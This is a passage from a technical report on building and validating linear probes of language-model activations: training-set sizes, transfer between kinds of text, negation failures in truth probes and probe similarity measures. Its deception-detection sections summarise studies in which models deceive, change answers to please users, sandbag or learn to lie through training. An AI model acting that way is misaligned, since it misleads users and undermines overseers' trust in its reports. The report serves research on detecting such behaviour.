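If transfer determines how much data a probe needs, a small pilot should make it possible to estimate the size of the full set. Checkervarty proposes the rule

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The rule interpolates linearly between two extremes. If every kind covers the others perfectly, T is 1 and R is 1. If no kind helps with any other, T is at the chance level of 0.5 and R is K. Multiplying R by the half-gain size for a single kind gives the half-gain size for the mixed set.

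For instruction-following with real conversations, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. With 17 texts for a single kind, the predicted size is 17 × 5.1, or about 87, close to the measured 75. For generated conversations, T is 0.80, so R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. With 11 texts for a single kind, the predicted size is 11 × 3.0 = 33, but the measured size was 117.

| Concept | Training texts | Predicted half-gain size | Measured half-gain size |
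|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 8 | 8 |
| High-stakes | Real | 21 | 16 |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 13 | 18 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 22 | 20 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 33 | 117 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 87 | 75 |

The large miss has two causes of roughly equal size. First, the rule gave an R of 3.0, but the measured median was 5.3, which would have given a prediction of 11 × 5.3 = 58. Second, the prediction combined medians, and the median of a set of ratios need not equal the ratio of the medians, which here is 117/11, or 10.6. The two can easily differ widely because the individual values of R ranged from 1.1 to 266.

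The rule's R was too low because the generated text overstated transfer. Probes trained on one kind of generated failure scored 0.80 on the other generated kinds, but only 0.66 on the real test sets, probably because a generator writes bad replies in a similar style whatever the kind of failure, and the probe picks up that style. With T = 0.66, R would be 4.4, closer to the measured 5.3. Builders should therefore measure transfer on real texts if they have any, and treat an R estimated from generated text as a minimum.

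The rule's R was within a factor of two of the measured value for twelve of the fourteen kinds with real text, and for eight of thirteen with generated text. The largest error was for conversations in which the assistant repeats its earlier answer, where the rule gave 3.1 and the measured value was 32. Within a concept, transfer also barely predicted which kinds would need more data, though it is useful for telling an easy concept from a demanding one.

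Checkervarty also tried to predict the half-gain size without generating text, testing 118 properties of the test sets, such as how cleanly the two classes separate. None predicted it better than knowing the concept did. For example, refusals were the easiest of the fourteen kinds of instruction failure to detect by every such measure, but had the third-largest half-gain size.

### Half the gain is not enough

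A probe trained on a set of the half-gain size makes only half of its total improvement, so a builder needs several times as many texts. With a steepness of k = 1, the probe makes 80% of its improvement at four times the half-gain size and 90% at nine times. With k = 2, it makes 94% at four times.

Checkervarty calls a curve saturated at the size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. This size is not a fixed multiple of the half-gain size. For a curve that rises by 0.45 in all, it is about 21 times the half-gain size with k = 1 and about 6 times with k = 2. With the detailed request, the high-stakes curves saturated at 110 to 170 texts, although half the improvement took only about 8. Three of the four curves for harmful replies saturated in the same range, and the other at 350. For instruction-following, two curves saturated at 350 and two were still rising at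 590.

The saturation point also depends on the model being probed, so a number such as 110 may not carry over from one model to another. Ten of the eighteen curves for three smaller models were still rising at 590 texts, compared with two of twelve for Gemma-3-27B-IT with the detailed request.

### Ten examples or eight hundred

An older study seems to suggest that much smaller sets can work. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. It used 41 datasets covering 14 tasks for training and eight datasets from three other tasks for testing. The probes were right about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

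Ten examples from each of 41 datasets make 410, and Checkervarty's curves for high-stakes and harmful replies had levelled off by that size on the main model. The larger sets had up to 32,800 examples, so the comparison begins near where Checkervarty's curves end. Ten per dataset is close to the 7 to 17 texts of a single kind that gave half the improvement in the newer study, and each dataset can also benefit from the examples in the others.

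The probes also relied on more than ten labelled examples per training dataset. Each probe read only a few of the model's attention heads, which Liu and colleagues chose by accuracy on 100 further examples from each dataset, adding 4,100 labelled examples in total. Someone with only 410 could not have chosen the heads this way.

Adding tasks generally raised the probes' accuracy, but adding examples from the same datasets had little effect. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on that set but only 54% on the eight other sets. Truth therefore seems to resemble instruction-following, in that examples of one kind don't cover the other kinds.

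Liu and colleagues' results support the common advice to collect more kinds of text before collecting more of each. In Checkervarty's results, the benefit depends on the concept. For the high-stakes concept, leaving out the target kind still gave 95% of the improvement. But a builder can't know whether a kind can be left out before measuring transfer, and measuring it requires some examples of every kind. It makes sense to include every kind at first and then decide how many of each to collect.

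### Setting a budget

Suppose a builder has listed five kinds of text for a new concept. The builder first runs a pilot with forty texts of each kind, half positive and half negative, each labelled with its kind. The builder trains a probe on each kind in turn, scores it on the other four, and averages the AUROCs to get T. The rule then gives R. Multiplying R by 17, the largest single-kind figure in Checkervarty's medians, gives a cautious half-gain size, and four times that is a reasonable size for the first training set.

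| T in the pilot | R | Half-gain size | First training set | Texts per kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 24 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 51 | 204 | 41 |
| 0.55 | 4.6 | 78 | 313 | 63 |

With a T of 0.75, the 200 pilot texts are already about the right number. With 0.55, the builder needs about a hundred more.

The builder then checks the estimate with a learning curve, by training probes on random halves of the set and on the whole set and scoring them on real texts that were set aside. If the whole set beats the halves by more than 0.01, the builder doubles the set and repeats the comparison. The builder should draw several random halves, because even with eight draws Checkervarty's estimates of such gains had standard errors of 0.005 to 0.01. If one kind still scores badly when the average has levelled off, the extra texts should go to that kind. If more texts of that kind don't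 help, the problem is probably in the generated texts or their labels.

All these numbers refer to distinct examples. A set of 41 texts built from 10 scenarios counts as fewer than 41 examples, for the same reason that 100 prompts built from 20 words count as about 24.

The final test needs texts that played no part in deciding when to stop. If a probe is right on 90 of 100 independent texts of one kind, the Wilson interval is 83% to 94%. Getting that precision for each of five kinds takes 500 test texts, more than any training set in the table. Even if a probe flags none of the harmless messages in a test, the test needs about 380 of them to bring the upper end of the interval for its false-alarm rate down to 1%.

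Studying the direction itself may require far more training texts than building a monitor does. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write 10,000 descriptions for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", and repeatedly trained a logistic regression on random draws of 2,000. Directions for the same concept typically had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, or angles of 26 to 37 degrees. The angles would probably have been larger with texts from new sources, because all the texts came from the same generator and any two draws shared some of them. Averaging the directions from many draws reduces this noise, but it can't make up for kinds of text that the dataset leaves out.

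The budgeting rule is based on three concepts, all properties of conversations, and one main probe design. It has no parameters fitted to the data, but Checkervarty checked it only on the same fourteen kinds that revealed the pattern. The sizes are also based on AUROC, measured on tests with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a monitor with a strict cut-off may need more data. For a concept like "concrete", studied with single nouns and a difference of means, nobody has measured whether 7 to 17 examples of a kind would be enough, so the learning curve is a safer guide than the rule.

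## Testing the set on kinds of text left out of it

Researchers usually test a probe on a random share of the prompt set, so the test texts have the same gaps as the training texts. Suppose a set for "high-stakes" has 100 texts of each of five kinds, and the builder keeps a random fifth for testing. Each test text then has about 80 texts of its own kind in the training data. If the builder forgot to include tool calls, neither the training texts nor the test texts contain any, so a high score is no evidence that the probe works on them.

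A stricter test leaves out a whole kind of text. The builder trains the probe on four kinds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each kind has been left out once. This imitates using the probe on a kind of text that nobody thought to include. If the AUROC is 0.96 on the random split and averages 0.80 on the left-out kinds, it would drop by about 0.16 on a forgotten kind. The drop could easily be larger, because the kinds on the list all come from one builder and often from one generator.

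The same test works for words and frames. With the eighty nouns in ten frames, the builder can leave out one of the five topics and two of the frames, which divides the 800 prompts into four groups.

| | Eight training frames | Two new frames |
|---|---|---|
| 64 nouns from four topics | 512 prompts, for training | 128 prompts |
| 16 nouns from a new topic | 128 prompts | 32 prompts |

If the score drops only for the new frames, the probe depends on the wording. If it drops only for the new nouns, the probe has learned particular words or topics. The 32 prompts where both are new best show how the probe will do on unfamiliar text, but they are too few for a reliable score. Five topics and five pairs of frames allow 25 rounds, in which every prompt falls into this group exactly once. Each round has its own probe, so averaging the 25 AUROCs is safer than pooling the scores that different probes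 give to the prompts.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Leaving out one kind of text shows whether the rest of the set covers it, but not which of the other kinds help. To find out, the builder trains a separate probe on each kind and scores every probe on all the kinds. The results form a transfer matrix, like this invented one for "high-stakes".

| Trained on | Medical notes | Tool use | Mental health | Average on the other kinds |
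|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Tool use | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mental health | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Both other kinds together | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.91 | |

The diagonal gives each probe's score on new texts of its own kind. These scores (0.97, 0.96 and 0.95) are all high, so each kind is learnable. A low score there would suggest bad labels or a hard kind of text, and would make the rest of that column largely uninformative.

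Each column shows how well probes trained on other kinds of text work on that column's kind. On tool use, a probe scores 0.62 when trained on medical notes, 0.58 when trained on mental health text and only 0.63 when trained on both, so the set needs tool calls. Probes trained on medical notes work well on mental health text, and vice versa, so a builder short of time could collect fewer prompts of either kind.

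Each row shows how well a probe trained on one kind of text scores on the other kinds. The tool-use probe scores 0.84 on medical notes, while the medical probe scores 0.62 on tool use. The medical probe may have learned words for illness, which don't help with a command that deletes a database. The average of the six off-diagonal scores, Checkervarty's T, is 0.78.

Small differences between cells mean little. With fifty positives and fifty negatives in a column, the score of a probe performing at chance has a standard error of about 0.06. Scores in the same row also come from the same probe, so they aren't independent.

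How well a probe works on other datasets can depend heavily on the kind of text it was trained on. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. Probes trained on natural text beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on artificial tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when trained on one counting task and tested on another.

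A probe that scores 0.05 separates the classes almost perfectly but puts them in the wrong order, while one that guesses scores about 0.5. This reversal happened in some of the best-known tests of probes for truth.

### Probes for truth and the word "not"

Researchers have varied the datasets for truth more than those for any other concept. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading truth from activations. Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a small network on labelled statements, while the method of Burns and colleagues needs no labels. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways" in LLaMA 30b, the model Levinstein and Herrmann name in their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Later papers most often cite the failure on negation. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal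 Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy on statements with "not" at roughly 20%.

A random split can miss this failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". On 478 held-out statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements handled both forms well.

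To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues used an idea from Bürger and colleagues, who had described two directions that separate true statements from false ones. One works for every statement, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". Suppose an activation consists of just these two signals, with strengths g (general) and r (reversing).

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score |
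|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (g, r) | 2g² + 2r² |
| Paris is in Australia | no | (−g, −r) | −2g² − 2r² |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (g, −r) | 2g² − 2r² |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−g, r) | −2g² + 2r² |

The scores come from the difference of means for the first two statements, which is (2g, 2r). This direction always gets those two right, but it ranks the true negation above the false one only if g is larger than r.

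Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.10. If we treat these shares as r² and g², the true negation scores 2 × (0.10 − 0.38) = −0.56 and the false one +0.56, so the false negation wrongly scores higher. At layer 12 the shares were about equal, at 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The reversing signal may reflect little more than whether the city and the country belong together, which a model can compute before it has processed "not".

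Adding negations to the prompt set corrects the direction. With all four statements in training, the true ones average (g, 0) and the false ones average (−g, 0). The difference is (2g, 0), so the reversing signal cancels regardless of its strength.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed such failures to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is good evidence that the model matters. But they tested only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures may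 therefore come from the choice of layer. A transfer matrix describes one model at one layer, so a builder who changes either should measure it again.

### What the wording alone would score

A probe's score in a cell of a transfer matrix is hard to judge without knowing what surface cues alone would score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a baseline called the transfer floor, which is the score of a word-only classifier trained and tested on the same datasets as the probe.

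The paper calculates floors for the datasets from Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study of truth directions. One dataset compares two numbers using "larger than", and another uses "smaller than". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Both | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

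A wording classifier can learn from the first dataset that a statement is true when a big number comes first. That rule is always wrong in the second dataset. The 13B model's probe scores 0.07 there, much like the rule. The 70B model's probe has evidently learned something in addition to wording, because it scores 0.55, which is near chance, where the rule would score 0. The translations share hardly any vocabulary with the number comparisons, so a score of 0.97 against a baseline of 0.49 is strong evidence of transfer.

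For cities, the floor from plain to negated statements was 0.35. A probe that scores 0.5 there does better than surface cues alone would, but it is still too inaccurate to use. A builder can print the floor beside each cell.

### From simple facts to other sorts of truth

Negation changes only one word, and other changes are harder to cover. Adding a more difficult kind of text to the training set does not always help. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. They attribute the gap to the extra reasoning steps, but acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, so length could be part of the cause.

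The instruction around a statement also affects the probe direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple facts, the probe directions became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. But several instructions gave similar directions, so the presence of a question seems to matter more than its wording.

Azizian and colleagues studied a model's own answers instead of ready-made statements. They used seven question sets and had another model judge whether each answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probes transferred among three sets of general knowledge questions, but less well between those sets and the biology and mathematics sets. Training on six sets and testing on the seventh still gave substantially lower scores than training on the seventh. A probe that chose among 16 small networks did no better.

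They also tested ways to set a cut-off that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task the probe had not seen. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the right answers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, got a more encouraging result from a similar test. They gave models questions with a right or wrong answer already filled in. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, then trained others on three datasets and tested those on a fourth. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three test datasets, except in the first column of scores.

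| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | Probe from three datasets on a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

For Qwen2-7B, probes trained on three other datasets did as well as probes trained on the dataset being tested. Variety may not be the only reason, because two of the datasets, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, both consist of multiple-choice questions, so when one is left out, a similar one remains. The average also leaves out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Cho and colleagues excluded it because its texts have a different structure. That is reasonable for studying geometry, but someone building a monitor would want to see the HaluEval result.

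The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. A filled-in wrong answer often conflicts with the answer the model would have given, while a model's own mistakes often involve facts it hasn't learned. Azizian and colleagues also used more distant tasks, including mathematical word problems. Training on several datasets seems to help most when one of them resembles the new kind of text. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets, so they were more likely to have a similar one than someone training on three.

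### Two sorts of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of kinds. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and collected statements about five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. On two kinds of lie that the researchers also tested, the probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance.

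In the first kind, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different one. Ying and colleagues compared these with cases that had the same question and user biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer. The question and biography therefore couldn't reveal the label.

In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The listener then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. The labels partly explain the low score, because a probe that detected only literal truth would learn from this set that true statements are lies and would score close to 0 on ordinary statements. Someone who defined a lie as a false statement would have labelled the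 set the opposite way. Researchers should therefore settle in the written definition whether playing a part counts as lying before they train a probe.

A probe trained on all the kinds of text together did about as well on each kind as the best single probe. This is surprising because the labels conflict. The probe has to rank truths above falsehoods in one setting and below them in the other. No direction could do both if the model represented the statements in the same way in both settings, so the instruction to play a dishonest person must change how the model represents them.

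Further training can also change the matrix, so a company that updates its chatbot can't assume the old matrix still holds. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. On lies told to please the user, probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 in the base 70B Llama but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### Failed transfer and shared directions

Results like these don't show that models have no general representation of truth, although some researchers have concluded that they do. In the table of statements about Paris, the general signal separates true from false across all four. A probe trained on the first two still fails on the others when the reversing signal is stronger, because both signals separate true from false in its training data.

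In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar case in real activations. They trained a probe on dishonest role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other deception datasets.

| Test dataset | Role-play probe | Role-play probe, selected components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.832 |

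On the third dataset, a follow-up to the insider trading scenario, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. To get the scores in the second column, Yoo and Skapars broke the role-play activations into their 100 main components and searched for the few that transferred best. Between 8 and 15 were enough, on average. The probe restricted to these components still learned its weights only from role-play, so the role-play texts contained most of the information needed, and the ordinary probe had relied on other components.

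The search used labelled examples from the test datasets, which a builder wouldn't have for a truly new kind of text. Its result therefore shows that a transferable signal existed, but not that a builder could have found it. When a language model instead chose the components using descriptions of the texts that activated them, the score rose to 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

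The opposite mistake is to treat a successful joint probe as proof of one general concept. Suppose the model represents truth in three kinds of text with three unrelated numbers, so that true and false statements have these activations:

- kind A: (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0)
- kind B: (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0)
- kind C: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1)

A probe trained on A and B can learn the weights (1, 1, 0), which classify both perfectly. It gives every text in C a score of 0, so its AUROC on C is 0.5. Adding C to the training data gives (1, 1, 1), which works for all three, although the kinds have nothing in common. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the single-task probes, and that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well.

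Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every kind of text they tested, so it could be a sum of this sort. Their result shows that one direction can work on all those kinds, which is enough for a monitor used only on them. To support a claim about truth in general, a probe has to work on a kind of text missing from its training data, as Cho and colleagues found for some of the models they tested.

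### Low cosines and probes that agree

Probes for the same concept can have a low cosine between their directions, although researchers often take a value near 0 to mean that two probes detect different things. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on ten separate samples of 500 texts from one dataset. Everything else was the same, but the average cosine between the probes was 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33.

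Random noise alone could produce this. Suppose each probe is a shared direction plus its own noise, and the squared length of the noise is n times that of the shared part. If the noise in different probes is unrelated, the cosine between two probes is 1/(1 + n). A cosine of 0.25 then means n is 3, so three quarters of each probe's squared length is noise.

A cosine between kinds therefore needs a comparison within each kind. The builder trains two probes on separate halves of kind A and two on separate halves of kind B. On the same assumptions, the cosine between the underlying directions is

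(cosine between A and B) / √(cosine within A × cosine within B)

where every probe has the same number of training texts. If the probes agree at 0.25 within each kind and at 0.20 between kinds, the corrected figure is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. What looked like two almost unrelated directions is mostly one. The correction hardly changes Noël's 0.37 between frames, because directions from two halves of the same frame agreed at 0.9995.

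Noise often does little harm to a probe's scores, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and barely at all along most others. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, x and y, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probe A has the weights (1, 1) and probe B has (1, −1), so their scores are x + y and x − y. The cosine between them is 0. But x varies so much more than y that the scores have a correlation of

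(10² − 1²) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 = 0.98

and the probes rank almost all texts in the same order.

Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, the Mahalanobis cosine:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so a builder can calculate it without computing the matrix. It explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For most pairs of kinds, the ordinary cosine was close to 0 whether transfer was good or bad. A probe for definitions scored 0.99 on facts, and one for lies told to please the user scored 0.60 on definitions.

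Azizian and colleagues had attributed failed transfer to the same ordinary cosine. In their data, its correlation with the change in AUROC was 0.59, which accounts for 35% of the variation. That relationship is real but far too weak to establish whether two probes detect the same thing.

The 98% is less surprising than it appears, because each kind's own probe separated its texts almost perfectly, and any probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores must separate them well too. The measure also doesn't save any labelling, since the builder needs labels for the new kind to train the second probe, and could use them to score the first probe directly. The measure is useful for explaining why the ordinary cosine is misleading.

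Two probes can agree on every text in a set and still detect different things, if the set contains no texts on which those things differ. For example, a probe for truth and a probe for "this city belongs with this country" rank plain statements about cities the same way, and only negated statements distinguish them.

### Removing cues from one dataset

Adding more kinds of text to a set takes a lot of work. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by changing the labels of a single dataset instead. They asked three small models questions from TriviaQA and collected right and wrong answers. A model's right answers may be shorter than its wrong ones, or phrased differently, and a probe can learn those differences instead of correctness.

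To fix this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right.

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | True | 1 |
| Short and correct | False | 0 |
| Long and wrong | True | 0 |
| Long and wrong | False | 1 |

Half of the short answers and half of the long ones have the label 1, so length alone doesn't predict the label. Neither does any other property of the answer alone, or the added word alone. The table below compares probes trained with these labels to probes trained in the usual way on right and wrong answers. All of them were trained only on TriviaQA.

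| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, usual labels | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new labels did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the usual labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if those probes had used cues that exist only in that dataset. A builder who looked only at a random split would have chosen the wrong labels for both models.

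It's less clear that the labels caused the improvement, because the probes with the new labels read the activation at the added word, while the others read the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues mention this, and also that a probe can still use length by combining it with the added word, since "short and True" and "long and False" always have the label 1. The best probes in the study were small neural networks, which can combine two separate cues in this way, unlike linear probes.

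The test datasets also contain short factual questions, much like TriviaQA. Azizian and colleagues found that such question sets transferred to each other anyway, and that the hard cases were biology and mathematics. Balancing the labels removes cues from the kinds of text a builder already has, but the builder needs new kinds of text to find out what those leave out.

### Kinds of deception that the datasets lack

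A dataset of true and false statements doesn't cover every kind of deception. A seller who is asked whether a car has ever broken down might reply, "It started first time this morning." The reply could be true and still be meant to mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with such statements. Someone who sorts statements only by whether they are true will label these misleading replies as honest or leave them out.

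The origin of the lies should also vary. Most examples resemble Luikham's instructed set, in which a prompt tells the model to lie. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models that had learned to lie through training, along with a broad set of prompted lies. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the lies learned through training. A transfer matrix for deception should therefore have separate rows and columns for instructed lies, lies learned through training, and misleading truths.

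### Responding to a weak column

When a probe trained on the other kinds of text scores poorly on one kind, the builder should first check that kind's own score on the diagonal and read some of its texts, since bad labels are the easiest explanation to test. A score far below 0.5 suggests a reversed label or a cue that changes sign, as with "not". If the transfer floor is just as low, the probe may be following the wording. Trying other layers may also help, because a failure at layer 7 may disappear by layer 16.

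If the weakness remains, the builder can add texts of that kind or narrow the stated population to exclude them. For example, the prompt set for a hospital chatbot's monitor doesn't need tool calls if the chatbot has no tools.

Once a kind of text is added to the training set, it can no longer test how the probe handles kinds it wasn't trained on. If tool calls were added because the probe failed on them, a good score on tool calls shows only that adding them fixed that failure. The builder should therefore set aside at least one kind of text until every other decision is final, preferably one that somebody else chose and wrote.

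## What a prompt set allows a study to claim

The claims "these eighty nouns are separable" and "the model uses concreteness when it writes" could both describe the same direction, but they need very different evidence. The table lists five claims a researcher might make about "concrete", with the design each one requires and the most common way of overstating it.

| Claim | Design it requires | Commonest overclaim |
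|---|---|---|
| These prompts are separable. | Labels fixed in advance and a score on prompts kept out of training | Calling the direction "concreteness" because the prompts were meant to express it |
| Concrete and abstract nouns are separable across wordings. | The same frames for both classes, new nouns and new frames in the test, and a word-only baseline | Counting ten frames around the same nouns as ten times the evidence |
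| Concreteness is readable across its kinds. | A published list of kinds, each left out of training in turn | Mixing the kinds, splitting at random and reporting one average |
| Model A represents concreteness better than model B. | The same texts for both models, in enough independent frames for a stable ranking | Ranking the models with a single wording |
| The model uses concreteness. | Changing activations along the direction and comparing the effect with that of equally disruptive random directions | Treating a high probe score, or a few striking steered answers, as proof |

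The original Gemma prompts support at most the claim about separable prompts, because each category had its own frame. The second round used shared frames, so it supports a claim about its twenty words across wordings, but not one about concrete and abstract nouns in general.

A study can also show that a model uses a direction without showing how broad a concept the direction represents. In experiments by Opiełka and colleagues, the vectors that changed answers most were tied to the format of the prompts. Repeating the steering test with Spanish antonyms gave a similar pattern, although steering worked less well overall.

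### One network, two sets of photographs

Researchers who study image models ran into the same problem earlier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene-classification network twice, using the same methods and changing only the labelled photographs. They used 19,733 photographs from the ADE20k dataset, then 10,103 from the Pascal dataset.

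One of the methods, NetDissect, names each neuron after a concept and scores the name by the Jaccard overlap between the parts of the images that activate the neuron and the parts labelled with the concept. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239 was named "pool-table" with ADE20k (0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (0.171). Both scores are above the method's cut-off of 0.04, so a researcher using either dataset alone would have accepted the name. The neuron might respond to both concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a name from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off in the other.

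They also computed a vector for each of 32 concepts from each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. This low similarity is weaker evidence than the neuron names, since noise alone can produce it. Scoring the ADE20k vectors on the Pascal photographs would have been a more direct test.

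Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents explain the results. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They advise using photographs similar to those the network was trained on. A few hundred prompts can't resemble everything a language model was trained on, so the practical equivalent is to limit the claim to the population the prompts sample.

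### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A model can contain readable information that it doesn't use. In one explanation that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, the concepts used to explain "bathroom" included "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", but all of these were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network therefore probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub.

Steering is the usual test of use, but the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

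w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where d is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets how much the direction corrects for variation within the classes. A small λ makes a large correction, and a very large one leaves d almost unchanged.

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so all directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with those probes shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means did. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations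 of layer, model and concept.

Sentiment was a partial exception, because the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker think this is largely because they used different texts for probing and steering.

In the invented example with four activations near the start of this report, the classifier's weights and the difference of means point in different directions. The first number represented the concept, the second tracked length, and the classifier's weights were (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1, but only the first change affects the concept. A push of the same length along the difference of means is (1.41, 0), which moves the activation 41% further towards the other class.

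If a probe direction fails to steer a model, the model may still use the concept. Researchers should try steering with the difference of means before concluding that it doesn't.

Successful steering needs a comparison too. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" while asking them factual questions. On questions that Llama had answered wrongly and inconsistently, its rate of declining to answer rose by 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised the rate by 7 points, so the "unknown" direction had a specific effect.

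They also looked at questions that Llama had got wrong but sometimes answered correctly when asked again. Steering corrected 11% of these, and the random direction corrected 6%. In Gemma, the "unknown" direction corrected 3% and the random one 9%. These groups contained only 71 and 35 questions, so the differences could easily be chance and are weak evidence that steering recovers knowledge.

Adding a direction shows whether it can change behaviour. To get evidence that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, the researcher also has to remove it and see whether the behaviour weakens.

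### An audit of 512 concepts

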